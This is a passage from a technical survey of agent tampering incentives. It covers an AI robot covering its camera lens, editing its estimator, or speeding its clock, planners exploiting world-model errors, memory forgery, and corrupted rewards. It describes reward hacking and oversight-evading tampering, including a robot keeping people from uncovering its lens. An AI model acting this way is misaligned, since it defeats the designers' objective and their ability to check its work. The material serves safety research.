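Suppose the robot sees the diamond on one side of a wall but will forget which side before it is time to push. If it guesses the side later, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it instead records the side by setting one of the estimator's parameters to 0 or 1, and reads it back later, it succeeds with probability 0.8. The robot doubles its chances this way without aiming to deceive itself. But the estimator may have used that parameter for something else, and a TI-ignoring robot ignores the damage from overwriting it because it plans as if its current estimator will make all later estimates.

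A robot that remembers its whole history gains nothing from a note about something it has already seen. For such a robot, the link matters only if the estimator contains information from elsewhere, such as a sign that an engineer has visited. Ignoring that information makes the robot perform somewhat worse. A designer who imposes the assumption and then trains the robot for performance therefore undermines it, because training will favour any way of using the ignored information.

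### Channels and time steps

The formal results assume that the agent receives percepts through one channel and acts through another, once per time step. A capable agent might try to bypass these channels. Everitt and Hutter consider one that builds a second pair, uses them to pursue its own agenda, and feeds its original sensors whatever scene its reward function scores highest.

Everitt and Hutter's answer is *action-observation grounding*. The agent chooses among policies that map histories of its original actions and percepts to its next original action, so it doesn't consider plans in which it thinks and acts through some other channel. It may still use its original actions to build new equipment, but only to improve what it receives through its original percepts. Grounding therefore does not stop it from covering its own lens. The idealized agents in their report have this property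 by definition, and they leave open how to guarantee it in a working system.

They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell as a warning. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to set the switches on a board of transistors, and scored each circuit on how well it produced a steady oscillation. Some high-scoring circuits were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

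The algorithm only chose switch settings, so it never left its search space. But the experimenters' account of what those settings could do was incomplete, because the board had an input that nobody had listed. Restricting the diamond robot to its official motor commands gives limited assurance for the same reason. If some pattern of commands disturbs the power supply and flips bits in memory, the robot can tamper with its estimator through the action channel its designers gave it.

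Where the channels begin is also a matter of convention. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) places the physical sensors and actuators inside the environment, so a percept is the signal entering the agent's computing core and an action is the command leaving it. A broken camera is then part of the environment's state. For agents that build new limbs or helpers, the car-factory paper defines an action as any sequence of commands to any device that might ever exist, and commands to devices that don't exist have no effect. This keeps the set of actions fixed while the agent's body changes, although the designer still has to know which signals leave the core.

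An agent may also have an incentive to tamper with its clock. If the robot earns 0.8 per step and can make its clock tick ten times as fast while the diamond is in the goal area, it earns 8 in the time it used to take to earn 0.8. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent might slow the steps in places where reward is low, or improve its hardware to get more thinking time per step. A diagram with a fixed sequence of time steps cannot represent these changes, so the absence of a path in it does not rule out an incentive to make them. An agent that copies itself onto several machines raises a similar problem, because the designer then has to decide which copy's percepts count.

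### The model is right about tampering

In the original example, the robot rejected tampering because its present estimator scored the push 0.8 and the tampered outcome 0. The score of 0 depends on what the robot has learned. Suppose the robot has rarely encountered pictures on lenses, and its model assigns a 0.9 probability that a "diamond" reading after such an action comes from a real diamond. Covering the lens now scores 0.9 and the push 0.8, so the robot covers the lens, although the real chance of success is 0. It makes the same mistake whenever the model's estimate is above 0.8.

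Both claims are true in this case. The robot is using its present beliefs and has no incentive to acquire false ones. But it is mistaken about what the picture does, and this mistake is hard to correct. If the robot overestimates the effect of its pushes, it will soon find out from a clear view of the empty goal area, whereas after it covers the lens, every reading is consistent with its error.

Everitt and colleagues usually use one diagram to describe both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most relevant aspects of reality. This argument is reasonable for facts the agent encounters repeatedly, but weaker for tampering, which the agent may never have tried or may try only once.

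More planning ability can make the problem worse if the model does not improve with it, because a planner that considers more plans is more likely to find and choose one that the model wrongly scores highly. Suppose each useless trick has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly scored at 0.9. A planner that considers 10 tricks has about a 1% chance of finding one that scores higher than the push, while a planner that considers 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

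Holtman notes that an agent with an imperfect model has an incentive to exploit prediction noise where the model is weak, and proposes lowering the scores of plans whose outcomes the model is unsure about. In the example, a deduction of 0.15 would lower the trick's score to 0.75, and the robot would choose the push again. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a training method in *MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization*. They subtract an estimate of the model's error from the reward at each step, and prove that the policy's real performance is at least as good as its lowered score, provided that the estimate never understates the error. That condition fails in the worst case for the robot, when its model is confident but wrong about pictures on lenses.

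### Estimator and planner count as one agent

In some systems, the planner exploits the estimator so heavily that the behavior seems to refute the no-incentive claims. The standard example comes from *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a recurrent network to predict a scene from the video game Doom where the player tries to survive fireballs thrown by monsters. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions. In early attempts, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and even made fireballs vanish as they formed.

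The controller could see the network's hidden state, which served as its belief state, and could steer that state through its actions. When the researchers made the imagined game nearly deterministic, the controller survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps there but only 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random survives about 210. When they made the predictions noisier, so that tricks no longer worked reliably, the controller averaged 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one.

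More recent results show that this failure is avoidable and easy to misdiagnose. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained policies on imagined runs for more than 150 tasks, including finding diamonds in Minecraft. Their agent imagines only about fifteen steps at a time and keeps retraining its model on fresh experience. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues studied agents that cannot collect new experience. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, existing methods failed completely, although there were no model errors left to exploit. Those methods cut imagined runs short and relied on estimates of the final states' values, but nothing in the data could correct those estimates. Poor results from planning in a model are therefore not enough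 to show that the planner was exploiting the model's errors.

Everitt and colleagues answer that their claims cover the planner and the world model together, not the planner alone. This is correct, since the Doom controller didn't alter the network's weights and the combined system did what its current predictions recommended. But the system still failed to put a diamond in the goal area, and its lack of incentive to tamper with itself doesn't make that failure any better for a designer who wanted one there. The distinction does help the designer locate the fault, and the remedy is a better model or a more cautious search.

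The boundary can also shift during training. Suppose the robot gathers video each day, and engineers retrain its world model on that video overnight and then keep whichever planner gets the highest predicted score from the *new* model. A planner that fills the day's video with pictures of diamonds may produce a model that gives it a high score. Selection over many rounds could favour such planners, even if each one plans honestly from moment to moment, because the engineers would in effect be rewarding future reports again. They can prevent this by scoring each day's planner with a model they froze before that planner collected any data.

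The Doom controller was merely ineffective, as Everitt and colleagues expect of such systems, and did slightly worse than random play. A system whose model has one narrow error would behave differently. The diamond robot that is wrong only about pictures, for example, could still get around rocks, reach the camera, and keep people from uncovering the lens.

### Training produces the agent in the diagram

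A diagram's utility nodes represent the objective that the designer wants the agent to optimize. Training produces a network that scored well on that objective in the training situations, but the network may not be optimizing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls choosing a good training objective *outer alignment* and getting the trained system to pursue it *inner alignment*. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to outer alignment.

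*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated the gap with an agent trained on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent could still play the game well, but it was pursuing something that had only coincided with the coin in training.

These objectives coincide even more closely. Suppose engineers train the diamond robot where it cannot reach its estimator. One network might optimize for what its present estimator would conclude, and another for the number its memory will later contain. Both push the diamond and earn 0.8 on average, so training scores cannot distinguish them. They behave differently only when the robot first gets the chance to edit its software, which is when the designer was relying on the difference.

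Letting the robot tamper during training does not solve this by itself, because training reinforces the edit if the installed estimator computes the reward. The designer has to compute the reward with a copy of the estimator that the robot can't reach, or build a planner that applies the present estimator to each imagined future. With such a planner, less of the robot's behaviour depends on training, but any learned shortcut inside it, such as a network that suggests promising actions, can still introduce the wrong objective.

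Everitt and colleagues say that an agent's behaviour depends on its training algorithm, data and random seed as well as its incentives. They study incentives because these indicate what agents will tend to do as they become more capable. Everitt and Hutter add that intelligent agents have a reason to approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning more closely, so results about ideal reasoners should become more relevant over time. That argument concerns how well an agent pursues its objective, but it does not show that the objective is the one in the diagram. A more modest defence is stronger. An objective that rewards tampering will cause trouble even if training works perfectly, so removing the incentive is worthwhile whether or not it is sufficient.

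### An agent made of the same material as its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make a more basic objection in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Standard theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, sees it through a screen, and can in principle have a complete model of it. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, so its model must leave things out. It is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so nothing in physics distinguishes the estimator from its surroundings.

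The criticism applies directly to the diagrams, which give the estimator, the action and the world separate nodes. In a trained network, the designer may not know which weights belong to Θ. The robot also has to predict what a modified version of itself would do, and that version may be as complex as the robot. Everitt and Hutter accept part of the criticism. They warn of subtle errors if an agent's notion of time or of its channels differs from the designer's, and leave the problem for later work.

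Leaving a component outside the modelled world can also create or remove an incentive by accident. Holtman describes an agent whose reward function is "Platonic", meaning that nothing in the agent's universe can change it, so the agent makes no effort to protect it. Earlier researchers analysed a shutdown design with a model of this kind and criticized the agent for showing no interest in preserving its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes that finding partly to the model. The car-factory paper puts the reward function inside the world, where other processes can damage it, but leaves the rest of the agent's computing machinery outside. Holtman expects that the same kind of proof would work with more of the machinery inside.

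Holtman's paper on counterfactual planning offers another answer, that a diagram can be either a theory of a world or a specification for something in it. In the paper's example, a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. If someone observes two ones and a score of 12, the diagram is wrong as a theory of the game, but as a specification it is still valid and the player has added wrongly.

A diagram with a private estimator and two well-defined channels is almost certainly wrong in some detail about a physical robot, but engineers can use it as a specification to build and test against. For the diamond robot, they would have to confirm that no other machine reads its memory and that its motor commands can't disturb its software. They would have to keep confirming this after the robot starts work, because it may be able to build a machine that reads its memory.

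## Whether an agent can tell that its memory has been rewritten

If a hacker, a power surge or one of its own earlier actions changes the diamond robot's memory, the robot can only search that same memory for signs of the change.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, asked whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could notice that its memory had been rewritten. Theories of ideal agents such as AIXI usually assume a perfect record of everything the agent has done and observed. Orseau and Ring dropped that assumption but kept the agent's program safe, to study damage to memory in isolation.

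### A record that the environment writes

Let m_t be the agent's memory at the start of step t, with m_1 empty. The agent takes an action, and the environment responds with an output o_t that replaces the entire memory:

m_{t+1} = o_t

An ordinary environment copies the old record and appends the latest action and observation. A memory-modifying environment can write any record. The agent chooses its next action as if the record m_t were its real history, and for now it does not consider that the record might be false.

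Orseau and Ring use four terms for such records. Below, π is the agent's policy, and ȧ_i and ȯ_i are the i-th action and observation in the record. The dots are a reminder that these may be altered.

| Record | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| True | It has grown by one pair per step, and nothing already in it has changed | m_t has t − 1 pairs for every t, and every later m_j begins with m_t |
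| Counterfeit | It is not true | One of those conditions fails |
| Policy-consistent | Each recorded action is the one the agent would have chosen, given the observations recorded before it | ȧ_i = π(ȯ_1 … ȯ_{i−1}) for every i |
| Watch-consistent | It has as many pairs as there have been steps | The present memory m_t has t − 1 pairs |

A true record can still contain false readings, such as those from a covered camera. The definition also doesn't state that each new pair must show the action the agent really took, a condition the first theorem needs.

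### What the agent can check

Suppose the robot pushes whenever its record is empty or its last reading was "no diamond", and waits whenever its last reading was "diamond". If its record shows a "diamond" reading followed by a push, the robot can tell that the record is false, because it would never push after that reading. This is an example of Theorem 1, that some records are provably counterfeit. The agent tests a record by recomputing each action from the observations recorded before it and comparing the result with the recorded action.

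The test can expose a forged observation as well as a forged action, but only if the real observation would have led to a different action, so a record that passes may still be forged. The test also requires the agent to still have the program that made the original choices. Orseau and Ring note that if the environment could also change the agent's code, the agent could no longer check its past actions, because its earlier self may have chosen differently. An agent that learns by adjusting a neural network has a similar problem even without an attacker, since it would need its old weights to recompute its old choices.

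One might hope that an agent with complicated enough behaviour would eventually catch any forger. Theorem 2 rules this out. The environment lets the record grow by N pairs, cuts off some of the newest ones, changes the last observation that remains, and starts again. With N = 4, the paper's construction keeps three of every four new pairs:

| Step | What happens | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
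| 1 | The robot pushes and the camera reads "no diamond" | push/no |
| 2 | The robot pushes and the camera reads "no diamond" | push/no, push/no |
| 3 | The robot pushes and the camera reads "diamond" | push/no, push/no, push/yes |
| 4 | The robot waits and the camera reads "diamond" | push/no, push/no, push/no |

At step 5 the robot reads "no diamond" at the end of its record, so it pushes again and may knock the diamond out of the goal area. Every action in the record is still consistent with the robot's policy. The altered reading came last, so no recorded action depended on it, and the robot's next action will be consistent with it because the robot uses that reading to choose the action. After 400 steps, the environment has rewritten the memory 100 times, and the robot has a record of 300 steps that is consistent with its policy.

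The environment can also extract more information from the agent than the agent can detect. In the example, the environment has received the robot's responses to both possible readings at step 3, but the robot remembers only one of the readings.

### Agents with a reliable clock

A clock would expose this forgery, because 400 steps have passed and the record contains only 300 pairs. Orseau and Ring therefore give the agent a tamper-proof clock, so a forger has to produce records that are both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. They prove their three theorems, but for the next three results they offer only "statements" with supporting arguments, because proofs would require more formalism. These results also assume a deterministic environment.

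Forging a memory is difficult because the environment has to be a computer program, and no program can compute everything an ideal agent would do. The environment therefore can't simply invent a past and fill in the agent's actions. Statement 1 avoids this problem for the prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. Suppose every observation is 0 in one world and 1 in another. In each world, the agent makes fewer wrong predictions than the number of bits in the shortest program for that world. After those errors, its behaviour can be simple enough for a program to reproduce.

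Let T be a step by which the agent has settled down in both worlds. The environment imitates the all-0 world for T steps. It then gives the agent a full-length record from the all-1 world, then one from the all-0 world, and keeps alternating. The environment's program contains a finite list of the agent's actions in each world up to step T and computes the later ones. Every record has the right length and the right actions, so the agent cannot find anything wrong with it, even though its entire remembered past changes at each step.

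Statement 2 extends this to the reward-maximizing agent, which in some environments stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) later supported that premise by showing that an agent like AIXI explores too little whichever universal prior it starts from, and never loses that prior's bias. A designer could make the agent explore more, but it must still spend a growing share of its time collecting reward. If the forger can predict when it will do so, the same trick works at those times.

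The knowledge-seeking agent, which also had no lasting use for the delusion box, is better at detecting that its memory has been rewritten. According to Statement 3, no environment can rewrite the agent's memory infinitely many times and keep it consistent with both the agent's policy and the clock. Suppose a program could keep predicting the agent's actions. Then there could be two environments that respond identically to the predicted actions and differently to all others. The agent would never take an action that distinguishes them, but an earlier theorem implies that it eventually would. So no program can keep predicting the agent's actions, and an environment therefore can't keep inventing a past that matches the agent's policy.

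Orseau and Ring point out that a forger might not need to predict anything if some simple transformation could turn the real record into a different but consistent one. Swapping every 0 and 1 would fail, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out other transformations. The earlier theorem concerns agents whose memory is safe, so it may not carry over to an agent under attack. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau adds that this version of the agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

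Even if Statement 3 is right, it sets no limit on how many forgeries will succeed before one fails, and a single false memory may cause serious harm. An agent that detects a forgery learns only that its record is wrong, not what happened.

### Why encryption is not a general answer

An agent could defend its record by encrypting or signing it so that nobody else can write a valid one. Orseau and Ring reply that this works, at best, in environments that let the agent influence what goes into its memory. The agent outputs only actions, and the environment writes the memory. In the all-0 world, for example, an action's only effect on the record is to appear in it, so the agent has nowhere to store an encrypted copy.

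Recorded actions can serve as a kind of signature if a forger can't predict them, which is roughly what protects the knowledge-seeking agent. A reward-maximizing agent that has settled into a routine acts predictably, so a forger can imitate its records. Orseau remarks in the interview that hiding or scrambling memory can only delay an attacker. Hibbard thinks it is more realistic to assume that the agent has a little secure memory for authentication keys, but this assumption restores part of the isolation that the model removes.

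Traces outside the agent might also help it detect a rewrite. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations can reduce how much of its history an agent needs to store. In its experiments, agents that could see spatial paths needed less memory to learn a good policy. A robot that finds fresh tracks where its record shows no movement would have a reason to doubt the record. But in Orseau and Ring's model, the observation of the tracks also reaches the agent through its memory, so the environment could remove that observation.

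### When random choices beat any fixed rule

Theorem 3 shows that unreliable memory changes which behaviour is best. AIXI is deterministic, which is no disadvantage when its memory is safe. Orseau and Ring construct an environment where every deterministic agent gets no reward but an agent that acts at random does well.

The environment wipes the memory at every step. After each of the first two actions, it leaves the agent with the same memory, o_0, which carries a reward of 0. From the third step on, it compares each new action with a_2, the agent's second action. It writes o_0 again if the two match and o_1, which carries a reward of 1, if they differ.

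A deterministic agent chooses a_2 when its memory is o_0. At step 3 its memory is o_0 again, so it repeats a_2, receives no reward, and ends the step with o_0 in memory. This repeats at every later step, so its average reward is 0. (The environment ignores the first action because the agent takes it with an empty memory and may act differently.) An agent with a reliable record would see that a_2 had failed and try something else.

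An agent that chooses uniformly at random from a set of |A| actions matches a_2 with probability 1/|A| at each step from the third on and earns a reward otherwise, so its long-run average reward is 1 − 1/|A|. The paper gives this average as 1/|A|, and Hibbard repeats that figure, but in the environment as defined, 1/|A| is the chance of earning nothing. The two expressions agree when there are two actions, but with four the average is 0.75, not 0.25. The theorem requires only an average above zero, so it holds with either figure.

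The agent doesn't need to act at random all the time. Suppose it goes left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time when its memory is o_0, and always goes right when its memory is o_1. In the 99% of runs where a_2 is "left", the agent eventually goes right by chance, earns a reward, and finds o_1 in its memory. From then on it goes right and earns a reward at every step. In the other 1% of runs, it earns a reward about half the time. Its overall average reward is about 0.995, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses at random. If it always went left after o_0, it would be deterministic and would earn nothing.

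The randomness must come from outside the memory the environment controls. Ordinary software calculates "random" numbers from a stored starting value, so if each wipe restores the same value, the agent makes the same choice every time. Hibbard likewise requires a source of truly random values that other agents can't read. He compares the theorem to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. A player whose choices the other can predict will always lose, while one who chooses at random wins half the time.

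However, forgeries are harder to detect when the agent acts randomly. Theorem 1 relies on a deterministic agent being able to rule out some records as impossible. If the agent chooses at random among all its actions, every sequence of actions is possible. An agent that nearly always goes left would have good reason to doubt a record of a hundred moves to the right, but a forger who knew the agent's action probabilities could generate more plausible records. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its history.

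### An agent that allows for false memories

The agents discussed so far have assumed that their memories were accurate. A *modification-aware* agent knows that its memory may be false, so it cannot be sure what it has done or how many steps have passed. Because of Theorem 3, Orseau and Ring let it choose actions at random, using a policy π̃(a|m) that gives the probability of each action a when the memory is m.

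They define the best such policy as the one with the highest expected utility from the start, averaged over all possible environments and weighted by their prior probabilities. They acknowledge that this is not very informative. An agent that finds itself with memory m needs to know which environments are likely to have produced m, and the definition gives no direct way to work this out.

An agent that tries to work out whether its memory has been rewritten runs into a regress. To evaluate an action, the agent has to predict what its later self will do with the memory it has then. That later self won't know what came before, so it will have to consider every earlier memory that could have led to its own, and what the agent would have done in each case. One of those cases is the present one, in which the agent is still deciding. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past and only has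 to reason forwards.

Orseau and Ring start with a simpler case, in which the agent only watches and its actions have no effect. They define the probability of finding memory m as

ρ*(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) Σ γ_t

The first sum runs over environments q, each with prior probability w_q. The second runs over the steps t at which q writes m. The weight γ_t decreases over time so that the total stays finite, and Γ is the sum of all the weights. The formula therefore measures the share of weighted time in which each environment shows the agent this memory. The agent can use it without knowing the current step.

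Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One environment always writes m, so it gives m a probability of 1. Another goes through all possible memories without repeating any and reaches m at step 3, so it gives m a probability of 1/8. If the two have equal priors, an agent that finds m in its memory should assign probability 8/9 to being in the first environment.

They include actions by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, whatever its policy. Each of the |A|^t sequences possible by step t gets weight 1/|A|^t. This stops the regress, because the agent no longer has to work out what its earlier selves would have chosen.

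The formula can also give strange answers. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its memory is a string of twenty 1s. In what Orseau and Ring call the "copycat" environment, the memory is a list of the agent's own actions, so only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible action sequences would produce this string. Another environment writes a 1 at each step whatever the agent does. With equal priors, the formula makes the second environment about a million times more likely. But if the agent's policy is to choose 1 every time, both environments were certain to produce this memory, and the odds should be even. The formula leaves out the agent's knowledge of its own policy, which the test in Theorem 1 depends on.

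The choice of weights also affects these probabilities. Weights that fall over time favour early steps, so long and complex memories seem less probable. Orseau and Ring suggest there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign the probabilities.

*Solomonoff induction without perfect memory*, a forum post, makes a similar proposal. It argues that an agent with imperfect memory has to infer both the past and the future from its present state, and it proposes penalizing hypotheses in which that state first appears late. Too strong a penalty would make the agent favour a "timeless" world that has always displayed its present memory, while too weak a penalty would make it favour a "Boltzmann brain" world, in which a very simple process eventually produces the memory without the remembered events having happened. These worlds closely resemble the two environments in the 8/9 example. The post chooses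 a penalty that suppresses both worlds about equally, so the answer again depends on a choice of weighting.

### Agents that their environment computes

The memory paper protects the agent's program. Its companion, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removes that protection in two stages. In the first, a *space-embedded* agent stores both its program and its memory in the environment, which can read and change them. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines what that program will be. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program.

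Acting randomly is not guaranteed to help an agent if the environment has access to the agent's program. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent's program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. So no reinforcement learning agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in all environments.

A *space-time-embedded* agent loses the separate machine as well. The environment now runs the agent's program, and so determines how much computation it gets. Actions and observations disappear from the formalism, leaving only the contents of the agent's part of the world, π_1, π_2 and so on. The value of a sequence of these is

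V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into π_t, and u is the utility of the sequence so far. The designer chooses only the initial contents π_1, taking those with the highest value that fit within a fixed number of bits, and the environment determines everything after that.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Suppose utility is 1 at each step while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy it. The best initial arrangement of cells is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest, and it may need complex mechanisms to detect and avoid gliders.

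This framework has no special provision for checking memories. If checking helps, the best initial program will do it. The framework also avoids the regress, since it ranks programs by their outcomes and doesn't require any program to reason about itself. But to use the ranking, a designer needs to know ρ, which amounts to knowing how the universe works. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and Hibbard objects that they provide no way to calculate it. In the interview, Orseau replies that they wanted a framework closer to the real world, and that if the result is hard to use, the difficulty comes from the real world.

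Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns a model of itself from its recorded history, including how well its earlier actions turned out. The agent can then estimate the value of protecting or improving itself without simulating a smarter version of itself. This lets it value secure memory, but a forged history would mislead it about itself as well as about the world.

### Later models of embedded agents

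More recent theory has mostly dealt with a different part of the problem, how an agent can treat its own actions as events in the world it is predicting. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct approach, a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts with a single universal distribution. They prove that this agent can fail even when each percept just copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. If they rescale the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1, the agent does learn deterministic environments.

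They prefer an earlier design, reflective AIXI, whose special oracle lets the agent consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. They write that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on the reflective approach. Their agents consider whole universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. These agents face their own regress, because each predicts what the others predict about it. The paper resolves this with a fixed point, a set of predictions that remain consistent when every agent uses them. A similar fixed point might help a modification-aware agent whose beliefs about its past and future depend on each other, but the paper does not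 apply the idea to memory. The fixed point also comes from an oracle that all the agents must share and that no computer can implement.

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe update on a single unbroken history of everything that has happened to them, and they trust that record. If such an agent were given a false record of standing idle for a hundred steps, it would treat the record as data. It might conclude that it was the sort of agent that stands idle, unless it had considered universes in which memories are rewritten. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an embedded agent can safely modify its own decision procedure or goals.

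*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents an embedded agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, such as the Game of Life. The paper is about continual learning, not security, but one result bears on memory. If the cells outside the agent's internal state that can influence that state within some number of steps are exactly the agent's input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one acting in a partially observed Markov decision process, and it can rely on the ordinary theory again.

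In a world like this, a glider breaks the condition if it reaches the agent's memory without passing through an input cell. A glider that enters through an input cell doesn't break it, even if it scrambles everything the agent has stored, because mathematically the glider is an observation and the scrambling is the agent's normal response to it.

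## What can be inferred once observations may be corrupted

An agent with an untouched estimator and a perfect memory can still hold a false belief forever if it cannot tell its observations from forgeries. Suppose the diamond robot considers two worlds possible. In one, the camera works perfectly and the diamond is in the goal area. In the other, the goal area is empty and a device on the camera's cable plays a recording of a diamond. The robot gives the first world a probability of 0.99. A "diamond" reading is equally likely in both worlds, so the probability is still 0.99 after a thousand readings. If the robot is in the second world, it never finds out, even though its estimator calculates correctly.

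A fact is *identifiable* if any two possible worlds that disagree about it would produce different observations. An agent can run tests, so this comparison has to cover every policy it could follow. For example, a robot can check whether its camera feed has been replaced by a recording of a diamond in the goal area by making a movement that would push a diamond out. A working camera would then show no diamond, while the recording would still show one. But a device that calculates what a working camera would have shown after each movement would pass every such test.

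Enough readings can overcome ordinary noise, but neither more readings nor better reasoning helps against a perfect forgery. The designer has to rule out some possible worlds in advance, either by assuming a limit on what a forger can do or by giving the agent a source of information that the forger can't tamper with.

### Rewards that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a simple case in which the agent always knows what state it is in, but the reward it sees may be false. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* adds a corruption function C to the ordinary decision process:

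observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in unaffected rooms. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption function.

They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward the agent loses compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start. Since the agent doesn't know the facts, they consider the worst-case regret over all the worlds it might be in.

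Theorem 11 covers the case where any corruption is possible. Suppose the house robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower, where it sees a reward of 1 per step, and the kitchen, where it sees 0. In one world, both rewards are true. In another, the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0, but corruption swaps the rewards the robot sees. The robot sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends k steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − k in the first world and k in the second. At least one of these is 50 or more, which is half the maximum possible regret of 100.

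The general proof pairs every world with a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the observed rewards stay the same. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the number of steps, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half the worst policy's, and the robot could do as well by tossing a coin at each step.

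This is unsurprising, since unrestricted corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Theorem 16 is more troubling because it holds even when corruption is rare and the task is easy. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states have false rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good states are common. For example, at least half of the states not known to be safe might have a true reward of at least 0.5. They compare an ordinary agent, which maximizes observed reward, with a Bayesian agent, which uses observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected *true* reward.

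Both can have long-run regret as high as 1 − 1/n per step when n states are not known to be safe, or 0.9 with ten such states. Suppose the ten states show rewards from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent decides that the state showing 1 is probably the best and settles there. In another possible world, the agent sees the same ten rewards, but the true reward is 0.1 in that state and 1 in the state showing 0.1. Only two of the ten observed rewards are false, yet the agent stays in the worst state forever. An agent that preferred some other state would fail in a different world.

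The theorem concerns the worst case. On average, a Bayesian agent whose prior correctly treats such swaps as rare will do well. The worst case still matters because the agent doesn't encounter false rewards at random. In the shower example, it prefers the state because the reward there is false. Similarly, an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

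If the agent can't get better evidence, it can at least optimize less hard. A *quantilising* agent visits every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Under the assumptions of Theorem 16, a suitable threshold keeps its average regret to at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

where |S| is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

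Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while the good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four good tiles, a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned an average true reward of about 0.77, while an ordinary Q-learning agent earned 0.009 because it spent nearly all its time on the false tile. With only one good tile, the same quantilising agent earned 0.05. Random choice helps when good states greatly outnumber false ones, but the designer may have no way to check whether they do.

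### Checking one place against another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the house robot learns the shower's reward only while it stands in the shower, where its sensor is broken, so no other observation can contradict the false reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

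They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and that at most q places corrupt reports. Theorem 19 states that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can reach every place and, for each state, can hear about that state's reward from

- at least one place known to be safe, or
- more than 2q places.

The second condition works by majority vote. At most q of the reports are false, so the true ones, which all agree, outnumber them. Suppose at most one place is corrupt. If the kitchen and the hallway both report that the shower is worth 0 while the shower itself reports 1, the robot can conclude that the shower is worth 0. Theorem 20 shows that the average regret of the Bayesian agent that failed in Theorem 16 now falls to zero over time.

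A smaller example isolates the effect of decoupling. There are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If both states report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, because both would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong. If each state reports only its own reward, reports of 0 and 1 leave three of the four combinations of rewards possible.

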